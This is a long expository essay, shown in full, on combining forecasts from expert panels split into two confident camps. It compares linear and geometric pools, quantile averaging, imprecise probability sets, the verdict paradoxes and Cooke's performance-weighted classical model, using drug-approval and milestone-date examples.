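Under the linear pool, approval of the first drug nearly doubles the chance that the second is approved, to 88%, although every member considers the two approvals unrelated. This increase can be justified if the camps disagree about how lenient the regulator is, because the first approval is then evidence for the high camp's view, which also affects the second drug's chances. Each camp considers the drugs unrelated only because it takes its own view of the regulator for granted. If the camps instead have separate disagreements about each drug's chemistry, the increase is not justified.

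Independence is also not always worth preserving. When someone rolls a fair die, "an even number" and "a one or a two" are independent, because half of all rolls are even and so are half of the rolls that land on one or two. This independence is an arithmetic coincidence, and a slight bias in the die would usually remove it. Pennock and Wellman likewise doubt that anyone building a model needs to preserve independence between elaborate combinations of events.

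Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless consider this failure more serious than the failure of external Bayesianity. They cite Kyburg and Pittarelli's argument that such a group will accept a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But a linear pool is a coherent set of probabilities, and bets priced by a single coherent set can't guarantee a loss. The group can face a sure loss only if it prices some bets with the pool and others as though the events were independent. This is a good reason to use one method throughout, but not a reason to prefer independence.

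The geometric pool preserved independence in the table, as it always does when there are only two events, but a third event can change this. Suppose two members agree that each drug has a 50% chance of success and that the drugs are unrelated. They disagree only about the chance of a takeover if both drugs succeed, which one member puts at 90% and the other at 10%. If the form also includes the takeover, the geometric pool lowers the chance that both drugs succeed from 25% to 17%, and the chance of each from 50% to 44%. It shifts probability away from outcomes whose details the members dispute, even if they agree about everything leading up to them.

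Genest and Wagner studied pooling rules in which the relative probability of two states depends only on the members' opinions about those two. They proved in 1987 that, with five or more possible states, only a dictatorship among these rules preserves every independence the members agree on. Pennock and Wellman required a rule to preserve only independences between the basic events on the list, but found that even this can't be combined with unanimity preservation unless there is a dictator. They also found that if all members agree that an event is independent of some of the others once the outcomes of all the rest are known, the geometric pool preserves that agreement.

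### Yes-or-no verdicts

Some panels have to give verdicts instead of probabilities. Suppose the drug will win approval this year if and only if its trial succeeds and the agency finishes its review on time. Three members vote on each question. The pattern of votes comes from *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023).

| | Trial succeeds | Review on time | Approval |
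|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average, with yes as 100% and no as 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for approval and a majority also rejects approval. The averages are coherent, since two events that each have a 67% chance can have a 33% chance of both happening.

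This is an instance of a general result. For suitably connected propositions, the axioms that lead to linear pooling for probabilities lead to dictatorship for verdicts. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List (2014) explain the difference by treating a verdict as a probability that can only be 0 or 1. A weighted average of zeros and ones usually falls in between, which isn't a verdict, and is certain to be 0 or 1 only if one member has all the weight. Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting, follows from the same general result when the propositions are comparisons such as "x is better than y".

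Dictatorship remains a problem on scales finer than yes and no. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner, 2014) describes a theorem about panels whose probabilities must come from a finite list, such as whole percentages. If there are at least three outcomes, and the pooled figure for each outcome depends only on the members' figures for that outcome, then the pooled figures either always match one member's or don't depend on anyone's. An organiser who uses whole percentages can still average and round, and at worst the results will add up to slightly more or less than 100%. When the only options are yes and no, rounding can produce a contradiction like the one in the table.

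For the same reason, averaging only postpones the problem if someone later needs verdicts. Counting every average in the table above 50% as a yes gives the same contradiction as the majority verdicts.

The usual remedy is to stop requiring that each verdict depend only on the votes on that proposition. The panel can vote on the two conditions and deduce the rest, in which case it would predict approval even though two of its three members disagree. Or it can vote on approval alone, without giving reasons. Hill's central bank committee faced the same choice with probabilities, and its result also depended on which questions it treated as basic.

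A panel with two camps avoids such contradictions if the members of each camp agree on everything. The larger camp then wins every vote, and its verdicts are consistent. The smaller camp has no influence, so the larger camp is in effect the dictator. The contradiction in the table can arise only when members reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Members 2 and 3 look like a camp on the question of approval, but one doubts the agency and the other doubts the trial.

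Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts doesn't stop members from misreporting strategically. Dietrich and List (2023) call a rule manipulable if a member can ever move the panel's probability towards her own by misreporting. For panels facing more than a single yes-or-no question, they prove that every rule is manipulable unless it has a dictator or sometimes overrules a panel that agrees about everything. A high-camp member who says 100% instead of 90% raises the drug panel's linear pool from 46% to 47%. If everyone in both camps exaggerated as much as possible, the pool would be 50%. Taking the median of an odd number of reports prevents manipulation on a single question, but medians for several connected events can be incoherent.

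### Which limits matter in practice

For a single yes-or-no question, most of these conflicts disappear. The geometric pool then satisfies eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity, and majority verdicts can't contradict one another. The Gallow–Bradley theorem still applies, but it restricts a user's beliefs about the forecasters, not the figure an organiser can publish.

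Genest's conflict mainly means that no single pooling rule suits every panel. A panel with a fixed list of outcomes can use the geometric pool, and one that reports only once can use the linear pool without worrying about the order of updating. The conflict constrains a standing panel that keeps adding outcomes and receiving news, unless its organiser keeps enough records to update the weights.

The problem with independence is harder to avoid when a user cares about combinations of events. An insurer that would be ruined only if both drugs won approval would face a 41% chance of ruin under the linear pool and a 9% chance under the geometric pool. Each rule's record on single approvals wouldn't settle which figure to use. The organiser has to ask the members why they disagree, and whether approval of the first drug would show that one camp had been right about the second.

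The result about verdicts applies to any body that must give consistent yes-or-no answers to connected questions. Such a body must choose between voting on the reasons and voting on the conclusion, but it can choose before anyone knows which side the choice will favour.

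## Forecasts of dates and amounts

When a panel forecasts a date or an amount, such as when AI will reach some level of ability or how many people a disease will kill, each member can give a probability distribution. An organiser can then average either the probabilities forecasters give to each value or the values they give for each percentile. When forecasters form two confident camps, the first method can put most of the probability near the two camps' forecasts, while the second can put most of it between them.

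### Averaging down the page or across it

Let Fᵢ(x) be forecaster i's probability that the quantity is at most x. Let Qᵢ(u) be the value that she gives a probability u of not exceeding, so Qᵢ(0.5) is her median. The linear pool averages the probabilities at each value:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

*Quantile averaging*, or the Vincent average, averages the values at each percentile:

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

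On a graph of the F curves, with values along the bottom and probabilities up the side, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

Suppose a panel is estimating when engineers will reach some milestone. Half the members give a normal distribution centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the other half give one centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 5 years. Any percentile of a normal distribution is its mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, so averaging the percentiles averages the means and the standard deviations. This gives a single hump centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, whereas the linear pool keeps both humps, one around 2030 and one around 2060.

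| Milestone reached | Early camp | Late camp | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 99% | Almost 0% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Between 2038 and 2052 | Almost 0% | 5% | 3% | 95% |
| After 2055 | Almost 0% | 84% | 42% | 0.2% |

Someone who has to prepare for the milestone would start at once if given the linear pool, and might wait ten years if given the quantile average. Yet both pools have a mean of 2045, because under either method the pooled mean is the weighted average of the members' means. The difference is in the spread. The linear pool's variance is

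σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are member i's mean and variance, and μ is the pooled mean. The first term is the average of the members' variances, here 14.5. The second is the variance of their means, which economists call disagreement, here 225. The total of 239.5 gives a standard deviation of 15.5 years, nearly all of it from disagreement.

The variance of a quantile average is never more than the average of the members' variances. It also doesn't depend on how far apart the members' means are, as Cooke (2022) shows in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. If the late camp moved from 2060 to 2160, the quantile average would move to 2095 and still have a standard deviation of 3.5 years.

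The quantile average also depends on the scale. If the panel reported in 2020, the camps' medians were 10 and 40 years away. Averaging those numbers gives 25 years, or 2045, while averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives 20 years, or 2040. The linear pool is the same on either scale.

### Rival possibilities or noise

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, offer a criterion for choosing between the linear pool and quantile averaging when there are no past results. The linear pool suits forecasts that represent rival possibilities, because it keeps the differences between them as part of the uncertainty. If each forecast is instead a noisy version of one correct distribution, the differences are like sampling error, and quantile averaging cancels them.

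They illustrated this with four simulated models of a year-long epidemic among 1,000 people. In two models, immunity lasts, which limits the total to 1,000 cases. In the other two, it wanes, so the disease could either die out after one wave or persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 cases. The linear pool had a hump in that range. The quantile average moved the hump down to between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that none of the models predicted.

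Howerton and colleagues compared the two using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. It adds up, over all values x, the squared difference between F(x) and the truth (1 if the outcome was at most x, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The linear pool scored better for 84% of simulated outcomes.

Quantile averaging did better for 54% of outcomes when the models forecast the number of cases in the worst week, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The worst week came in the first wave, before waning immunity could matter, so the models differed mainly in their assumed transmission rates. The better method therefore depended on the question, even with the same four models. The simulated outcomes all came from processes like those in the models, so the exercise illustrates the criterion but doesn't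 show how often real disagreements are of either kind.

For the milestone, quantile averaging implies that both camps are wrong. If the date turns out to be 2045, the early camp will have missed by 7.5 of its own standard deviations and the late camp by 3. That is possible, but it is a strong claim to attribute to a panel when none of its members believes it.

### The case against the extra width

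The linear pool is sometimes too wide. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) prove in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* that if forecasters' variances match their squared errors on average over many questions, the pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. The pool adds disagreement to the average variance, while averaging the means cancels some of the forecasters' errors and so reduces the expected squared error by the same amount.

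Suppose inflation differs from its usual rate by the sum of three independent parts, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster sees the first part, another sees the second, and nobody sees the third. Each forecaster correctly states a variance of 2. The linear pool's variance is 2.5 on average, but the expected squared error of its mean is only 1.5. The quantile average has a variance of 2, which is closer but still too large. In this example, the size of the forecasters' disagreement also doesn't help predict the size of the error.

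Knüppel and Krüger therefore propose a *centred linear pool*, which shifts every member's distribution to the pooled mean before averaging. It did better than the ordinary linear pool in their simulations and on inflation forecasts. For the milestone, it would centre both humps on 2045, so it has the same drawback as quantile averaging. They also note that the linear pool's extra variance can be desirable when the members' variances are too small.

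In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2026) defends linear pooling under kernel scores, a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and the CRPS. Each of these scores implies a measure of the distance between two distributions, and the linear pool has the smallest average distance from the members. These distances are the same in both directions, so the best pool does not depend on the direction of measurement, as it does with relative entropy.

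Krüger also proves that the linear pool's score beats the members' average score by an amount that doesn't depend on the outcome. That amount is the disagreement among the members, measured by the same kind of distance. The table gives the CRPS, in years, for three possible dates of the milestone.

| Milestone reached in | Average of members' scores | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
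| 2030 | 13.8 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| 2045 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 2060 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The linear pool is 6.5 better than the average member in every row. The quantile average is hardly better than the average member if one camp is right but far better if the truth is in the middle.

Suppose a user thinks that either the quantile average is the correct distribution or one of the two camps is right, with each camp equally likely. Because the distances are symmetric, the quantile average has the better expected CRPS only if she thinks it has more than a 50% chance of being correct.

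The linear pool is still not calibrated. Krüger extends the result about twice the disagreement to all kernel scores, but also proves that averaging the quantiles of calibrated forecasts generally does not produce a calibrated forecast. Under the CRPS, quantile averaging is also underconfident, though usually less so than the linear pool.

### Trimming and sloping lines

Several methods, including trimming, keep some of the disagreement. An organiser can drop the outlying forecasts (exterior trimming) or, if the pool is too narrow, drop the middle ones to widen it. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* calls the second method interior trimming.

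Exterior trimming, which drops the same number of forecasts from each end, again leaves an even split unchanged, but it can eliminate a small camp. If eight of ten members forecast an early date and two a late one, dropping the two earliest and two latest forecasts leaves six early ones. Dropping the late camp is sensible if its members made a technical error, but not if they noticed a real possibility that the others missed.

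The median is the most extreme form of exterior trimming. With an odd number of forecasters, the result is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities at each value or of the values at each percentile. As on a yes-or-no question, an eleventh member could decide which camp's forecast the median returns. With five members in each camp, the median is usually the midpoint between the two middle forecasts. Averaging their probabilities gives the linear pool, while averaging their values gives the quantile average, so one still has to choose between the two methods.

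Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, propose drawing many parallel lines that slope down across the graph of the F curves and averaging the points where each line crosses the curves. An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging, and 90° gives the linear pool. The mean is the same at every angle. At angles below 90°, the variance is lower than the linear pool's. For symmetric, single-humped distributions of the same shape and width, the variance rises steadily with the angle.

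On a split panel, an intermediate angle moves probability into the gap between the camps. If the time axis is scaled to run from the early camp's 1st percentile to the late camp's 99th, the chance of reaching the milestone between 2038 and 2052 is about 61% at 45° and 10% at 80°. Taylor and Meng choose the angle that would have scored best in the past. Yu, Taylor and Meng's *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* lets the angle vary across the distribution, because one method may be better in the tails and the other in the middle.

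### What happened on real forecasts

The case for quantile averaging began with economic forecasts. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared quantile averaging with the linear pool on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

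Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison on a longer record, through the end of 2023, and added the European Central Bank's survey. They also used weekly forecasts of Covid deaths for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and three statistical models' forecasts of Nordic electricity prices. The table compares each method's score with the linear pool's, using equal weights.

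| Forecasts | Quantile averaging | Angular averaging |
|---|---|---|
| US growth | 0.2% worse | 0.6% better |
| US inflation | 1.4% better | 1.6% better |
| Euro-area growth | 1.3% worse | Same |
| Euro-area inflation | 1.6% worse | Same |
| Euro-area unemployment | 2.9% worse | 0.9% worse |
| Covid deaths, whole US | 5.5% better | 4.8% better |
| Covid deaths, average of all 52 series | 5.0% worse | 0.8% better |
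| Electricity prices | 1.4% worse | 0.6% better |

The early advantage of quantile averaging mostly disappears in this wider comparison. Angular averaging seldom does worse than the linear pool, but its gains are small, and choosing the angle requires a track record. The linear pool with exterior trimming was the best method for the Covid forecasts as a whole, 2.8% better than the untrimmed pool.

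Cooke found much larger differences between pooling methods when the forecasts came from experts. He examined 49 studies in which 530 experts gave percentiles for quantities in their own fields, including 580 whose true values were known. For each study, he tested whether the true values fell between the pooled percentiles about as often as they should. Quantile averaging failed at the 5% significance level in 28 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool failed in 2. Only 26% of the individual experts passed the same test. Their intervals were often too narrow, and quantile averaging gives an interval of average width, so its intervals were often too narrow as well.

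Cooke still recommends quantile averaging for interpolation. If experts have estimated how much a plume of pollution spreads at 10 km and 20 km from its source, averaging the percentiles of those two estimates gives a reasonable estimate for 15 km. The linear pool could make the estimate for 15 km more uncertain than the one for 20 km.

These studies compared average performance and didn't analyze panels with two camps separately. Cooke's results are probably the most relevant to such panels, because confident camps that are far apart are likely to include overconfident people.

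### Telling the two cases apart in advance

A large split between confident camps usually favours the linear pool, but an organiser can check whether it does before the outcome is known. One check follows from Knüppel and Krüger's arithmetic. If the members' variances are right on average, the expected squared error of the pooled mean equals the average variance minus the average disagreement. A squared error can't be negative, so over many questions the average disagreement can't exceed the average variance. On the milestone, the disagreement is 225 and the average variance is 14.5. If the members state similar variances on other questions, they can split this widely on at most about 6% of them. If they split this widely more often, at least some of them are overconfident, and the main argument against the linear pool's extra width no longer applies.

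Another check is to add forecasters. If the forecasts are noisy estimates of a single date, new ones should begin to fill the gap between 2030 and 2060. If the gap stays empty, noise is a poor explanation for the split.

The organiser can ask the early camp what it would forecast if the late camp's main assumption were true, as with the drug panel's high camp. An answer of 2060 suggests rival possibilities. The organiser should repeat this check for each quantity, since an assumption that divides the panel on one question may not matter for another, as with waning immunity.

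A panel can contain both kinds of difference. Howerton and colleagues note that forecasts may fall into groups with similar assumptions, in which case one method is needed to combine forecasts within each group and another to combine the groups. Suppose the five early forecasters centre their distributions on 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. Quantile averaging within the camp gives a distribution centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years, which is reasonable if the differences between the members are noise and they aren't overconfident. The organiser can do the same for the late camp, then combine the two results with a linear pool, which preserves the 30-year difference between the camps.

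## Reporting the camps instead of combining them

An organiser can combine the forecasts within each camp and publish the two results separately. The user then learns that the panel split and has to decide what to do about it. The report can present a set of probabilities, a breakdown by camp, or scenarios each based on one camp's assumptions.

### A set of probabilities

Elkin and Pettigrew compare two *imprecise* pooling rules, which return a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the drug panel, the *members-only set* contains only 2% and 90%. The *filled-in set* also contains every number in between, because it includes all weighted averages of the members' probabilities.

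Both versions satisfy eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity without a dictator. Genest's theorem rules out this combination for any pooling rule that returns a single number. If everyone learns of a trial result that multiplies the odds of approval by four, the members-only set becomes 7.5% and 97%, whether the organiser pools before or after the news.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend the filled-in set with an argument from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi distinguished the consensus that people reach by investigating a question from the common ground they need before they start. To find common ground, a panel should rule out only what everyone has reason to rule out. No member of the drug panel puts approval below 2% or above 90%, so the panel can rule out those values. Every member also rejects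 46%, but that is a weighted average of their forecasts, and Levi thought a panel should keep such averages open as possible ways of resolving the dispute. In *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities*, Ojea Quintana extends the idea of common ground to people who disagree even about which outcomes are possible, as scientists may during a scientific revolution.

Filling in the set can add distributions that contradict something every forecaster agrees on. All ten forecasters considered the approvals of two drugs unrelated, but under the average of the two camps, approval of the first raised the chance of the second from 46% to 88%. The filled-in set includes that average, unlike the members-only set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that across the filled-in set, the chance of the second approval still ranges from 2% to 90% after the first approval, the same as before it. That helps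 a user who always acts on the whole set, but not one who picks a single distribution from it.

### Camps, reasons and scenarios

Neither kind of set shows how many members are in each camp or why they disagree. A breakdown by camp does.

| | Low camp | High camp |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Median forecast | 2% | 90% |
| Main reason | Most similar drugs failed | The biological mechanism is convincing |
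| Would reconsider if | New evidence confirmed the mechanism | The mechanism turned out not to matter |

Getting useful reasons from experts takes some work. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes bringing a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature to interviews with experts. The colleague points out when an expert's answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often, the expert knows about it but distrusts the measurements, and the organiser learns a reason for the disagreement.

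A breakdown should also state how the organiser chose the panel, because the sizes of the camps may not show how common each view is. Morgan chooses experts to cover all the main views in a field, not to represent how common each one is, so an even split may only reflect the choice of experts. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) quotes American guidance on earthquake hazards, under which an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if the aim is to represent the whole community of experts.

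A scenario report would give approval a 90% chance if the mechanism matters and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If both camps accept both figures, they disagree only about whether the mechanism matters. To find out, the organiser has to ask the low camp what it would forecast if the mechanism mattered. If the answer is 40% rather than 90%, the camps also disagree about something else.

Readers may assume that scenarios without probabilities are equally likely. One remedy is to ask each member how likely each scenario is. Morgan describes a study of the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, in which experts judged the relative likelihood of different models of the underlying biological processes. Readers can then use the experts' weights or substitute their own.

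### Checking that there are two clusters

Before describing camps, an organiser should check that they aren't an accident of a small sample. Suppose opinion in a field is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with no camps. A random panel of four still has a 13% chance of splitting into two pairs at least 40 points apart. The chance of a gap that wide with at least two members on each side is 4% for a panel of ten and below 0.1% for a panel of twenty.

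A common formal check is the dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan introduced in 1985. It finds the single-humped distribution that best fits the reports and measures the dip, the largest vertical distance between that distribution's cumulative curve and the reports' own. The analyst then compares the dip with those of random samples from a uniform distribution. With ten reports, the dip can range from 0.05 to 0.25. The drug panel has a dip of 0.25, the clearest possible sign of two humps. If nine members said 2% and one said 90%, the dip would be 0.05, so the test can't detect a lone dissenter.

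Another measure, the bimodality coefficient, is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided the reports are and kurtosis how heavy their tails are. It is about 0.56 for an even spread, and higher values suggest two clusters. The coefficient is 1, its maximum, for the drug panel and also for the panel with one dissenter. But it can exceed 0.56 for a single lopsided cluster, which is a common pattern when most forecasts are close to zero.

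Both measures are weak on small panels. If the camps are less tidy than the drug panel's, ten reports are often too few for the dip test to detect them, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the panel is united. The result can also depend on whether the reports are compared as probabilities or as log odds. If five members say 0.01% and five say 2%, they are only about two percentage points apart in probability, but nearly as far apart in log odds as the drug panel's camps.

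Asking the panel a second, related question may be more informative than running a second test. If the panel again splits five to five, the chance that the same five members would be on the low side by luck is only 1 in 252. The organiser of a ten-member panel can also simply publish all ten forecasts.

### Making a decision from a set

Suppose the panel reports to a company that sells a rival drug. If the new drug wins approval and the company hasn't prepared, it will lose 100. Full preparation costs 40 and prevents the loss. Partial preparation costs 20 and reduces the loss to 40.

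| | Cost if approved | Cost if not | Expected at 2% | Expected at 30% | Expected at 46% | Expected at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 46 | 90 |
| Partial preparation | 60 | 20 | 21 | 32 | 38 | 56 |
| Full preparation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The company would do nothing if it used the geometric pool's 30%, and would prepare partially if it used the linear pool's 46%.

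With a set, the company could judge each option by its worst case, the highest expected cost under any probability in the set. The worst case is 90 for no preparation, 56 for partial preparation and 40 for full preparation, so the company would prepare fully. Including the probabilities between the two camps would make no difference, because the worst case is always at one end of the set. Under this rule, the high camp determines the decision whatever its size. If nine members said 2% and only one said 90%, the linear pool would be 11% and doing nothing would have an expected cost of 11, but the company would still spend 40 under the worst-case rule.

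A more permissive rule, also from Levi, keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. With the members-only set, the rule excludes partial preparation, because the low camp would do nothing and the high camp would prepare fully. With the filled-in set, all three options remain, because partial preparation is best for any probability between 33% and 50%.

A company that considers the camps equally likely to be right needs a hedge, and partial preparation has the lowest expected cost. No forecaster would choose it, because each camp is too confident to see any need for one, but it would be strange to exclude it for that reason. The company's need for a hedge is a practical reason to include the middle figures in the set, even if nobody on the panel believes them.

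*Maximality*, which Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, is even more permissive. It excludes an option only if some alternative is better than it under every probability in the set. Partial preparation remains permissible even with the members-only set, because it is better than full preparation under the low camp's probability and better than doing nothing under the high camp's. But maximality would exclude a supplier's offer of the same full protection for 50.

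If all members value the outcomes the same way and expect one option to be better than another, the worst-case rule and maximality both respect that preference. Elkin and Pettigrew report a proof by Mongin that linear pools are the only single-number rules that always do. The geometric pool, for example, gave "undecided" a probability of 62% when two camps each gave it 9.9%. Someone acting on that pool would accept an even bet on "undecided" that every member would refuse.

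### Objections to reporting a set

A user learns very little from an interval of 2% to 90%. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the drug wins approval. A group that trades only when no member objects would buy the ticket for at most 2 and sell it for at least 90, so it would not trade at any price between 2 and 90. The decision theorist Robert Nau also objects that adding members can only widen such a set, although more opinions should allow greater precision. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that larger groups have less common ground, and that uncertainty should shrink through investigation, not pooling. This is a good defence of the set as a description of what the panel agrees on, but it is little help to someone who must act today.

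Sets also give extreme opinions a lot of influence. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an expert who knows the group will report a set can submit a figure close to 0% or 100% and stretch the set almost to that extreme. The organiser can't reduce the expert's weight, because sets have no weights. Stewart and Ojea Quintana would say that people needn't look for common ground with someone they consider badly informed, but the organiser can then only include the expert fully or leave them out. Reporting the sizes of the camps at least lets the user see that the extreme figure came from one person.

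New information can widen a set. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides it, and all ten forecasters give heads 50%. Later, an insider who has seen both the coin and the regulator's unpublished decision reveals only whether they "match" (heads with approval, or tails without it). If they match, the low camp now gives heads 2% and the high camp gives it 90%. If they don't, the low camp gives heads 98% and the high camp gives it 10%. Either way, a unanimous 50% becomes a wide split, which statisticians call *dilation*.

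Dilation can even make someone avoid free information. Before the announcement, a user of the worst-case rule would accept a bet that wins 60 on heads and loses 50 on tails. Afterwards she would refuse it, whatever the insider said. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that dilation happens, but expect evidence to generally narrow sets. Every forecaster in the example updates correctly, and the camps do now disagree about the coin, so the example seems a better argument against the worst-case rule than against reporting the split.

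Finally, someone still has to choose, and may not be able to tell which camp is right. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, imagines an official planning London's flood defences for the next fifty years. The official asks ten experts whether the Thames will rise by more than 50 cm. Their answers range from "unlikely" to "very likely", and he can't judge who is right. Pressing the experts to agree may not help, because people often move towards the view of the best-known expert instead of the best argument. Roussos cautiously recommends linear pooling among the standard rules, but argues that every pooling method involves value judgements hidden in the choice of a scoring rule. He therefore turns to making decisions without a single number, using the confidence approach on which Hill's pooling rule is based. Either way, the official relies on somebody's value judgements,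 but he can at least see this if the report shows the camps.

### The dispute over combining experts

Researchers who interview experts about climate and other risks have argued for decades about whether to combine their judgements. Morgan thinks it is generally better to show the range of opinion than to combine it. He warns that if experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, adds that the share of experts who hold a view doesn't measure how likely it is to be correct. In river restoration, *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* suggests that large differences may reflect schools of thought, and that analysts may do best to examine each school separately.

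If experts' distributions will go into a non-linear model, analysts should pool only after calculating the result for each camp, as with the institution's expected life. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, and one camp puts both at 1 while the other puts both at 10. The camps' results are 1 and 100, but averaging each input first gives 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30. Morgan also says that analysts should never combine experts' distributions in such cases, but this rule is too strict because pooling the camps' results avoids the problem.

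Those who favour combining point to the poor record of individual experts. *Uncertainty Analysis Comes to Integrated Assessment Models for Climate Change…and Conversely* (Cooke, 2012) describes panels that estimated the consequences of nuclear accidents. Only 6 of 40 experts passed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level on questions from their own fields with known answers. Combining the experts generally improved accuracy, and even equal weights gave acceptable results in most panels. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) examines 33 further applications and finds that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. A reader who picks a favourite from a range of experts is therefore likely to pick a badly calibrated one. Formal methods have also been used in climate research, where *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016)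 merges two conflicting analyses of Antarctic ice loss.

Cooke and Goossens answer the complaint that a combined distribution may represent nobody by aiming for "rational consensus", in which the parties agree on a method of combination before they know its result. Nobody has to adopt the result as a personal belief. A party may still withdraw because the result harms its interests, but Cooke and Goossens count dissent as rational only if the party shows that the method violated a condition for rational consensus that nobody had raised before. This seems a fair defence of using a combined figure for a decision, though it doesn't justify presenting that figure as what the experts think.

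An organiser can publish a combined figure alongside the opinions behind it, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The nuclear study published the experts' assessments and written reasons without revealing who gave which. Cooke and Goossens also accept that rational consensus is impossible without relevant test questions that have known answers. When there are none, they think analysts should settle for surveying expert opinion or balancing the interests of different groups. Past approval decisions could provide test questions for the drug panel. The case for replacing the camps with a single figure is much weaker when there are no useful precedents.

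## Using further evidence to weigh the camps

A user who has a separate forecast from each camp can still get a single number if she can find out how much to trust each one. She can check which camp better predicted later events, test the members on questions with known answers, or ask them to predict one another's answers.

### Camps as rival hypotheses

She can treat the camps as rival hypotheses and update their weights by Bayes' rule, as Evans and Guo do. For the drug panel, a good trial result had an 80% chance of appearing if the drug was going to be approved and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Seeing that result raised the high camp's weight from 50% to 78% and gave a pooled figure of 77%.

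The linear pool also gives 77% if she pools before updating, because P(E), the probability a camp gave the evidence, cancels. A camp's new weight is proportional to wP(E), where w is its old weight, and its updated forecast for approval (A) is P(A and E)/P(E). Multiplying the two leaves wP(A and E), which is the camp's contribution to the original pool's probability of A and E. A bad result, with the 80% and 20% reversed, would raise the low camp's weight to 75% and lower the pool to 18%.

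This method assumes that one of the candidates is right, so it can give a poor forecast when both camps are wrong. Suppose the camps had also said 2% and 90% for ten earlier drugs, and regulators approved five of them. Each approval multiplies the odds in favour of the high camp by 45 (0.90/0.02), and each refusal divides them by 9.8 (0.98/0.10). After five of each, the odds are about 2,000 to 1, because the low camp's forecasts were even further off than the high camp's. The pooled forecast for the next drug is then 90%, although regulators approved only half of the earlier drugs.

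She can guard against this by adding a third candidate whose forecast is always 46%. If all three start with equal weights, the third candidate ends up with about 160 times the high camp's weight, and the pooled forecast stays close to 46%.

### Weights from a track record

Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from the late 1980s, weights experts by their performance on a test. They answer *calibration questions* from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If her percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest.

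Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* measures the departure from those shares as

D = 2N × Σ sⱼ × ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

where N is the number of questions, pⱼ is the expected share for interval j, and sⱼ is the share observed. The *statistical accuracy* score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would have a D at least this large, using a standard approximation. On ten questions, an expert with one, four, four and one true values in the four intervals scores 0.83. An overconfident expert with three, two, two and three scores 0.002.

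The second score, *information*, measures how concentrated her distributions are compared with a flat one over a range that covers everyone's answers. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of her 90% intervals. An expert's weight before rescaling is

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

where C is her accuracy score, I is her information score, and α is a cut-off. The cut-off is needed to ensure that, in the long run, experts get the best expected weight by reporting what they believe. The analyst then uses the weights in a linear pool.

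Accuracy affects the product far more than informativeness does. If the milestone panel's early camp consisted of people like the overconfident expert, and its late camp of people like the accurate one, the late camp would get more than 99% of the weight, even without a cut-off and even if the early camp's forecasts were three times as informative.

Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the pool the best combined score. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that this typically leaves only one or two experts with weight. Cooke argues that those experts already capture what the others contributed, but this is hard to accept when the excluded experts make up the entire other camp.

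### How well the weights work

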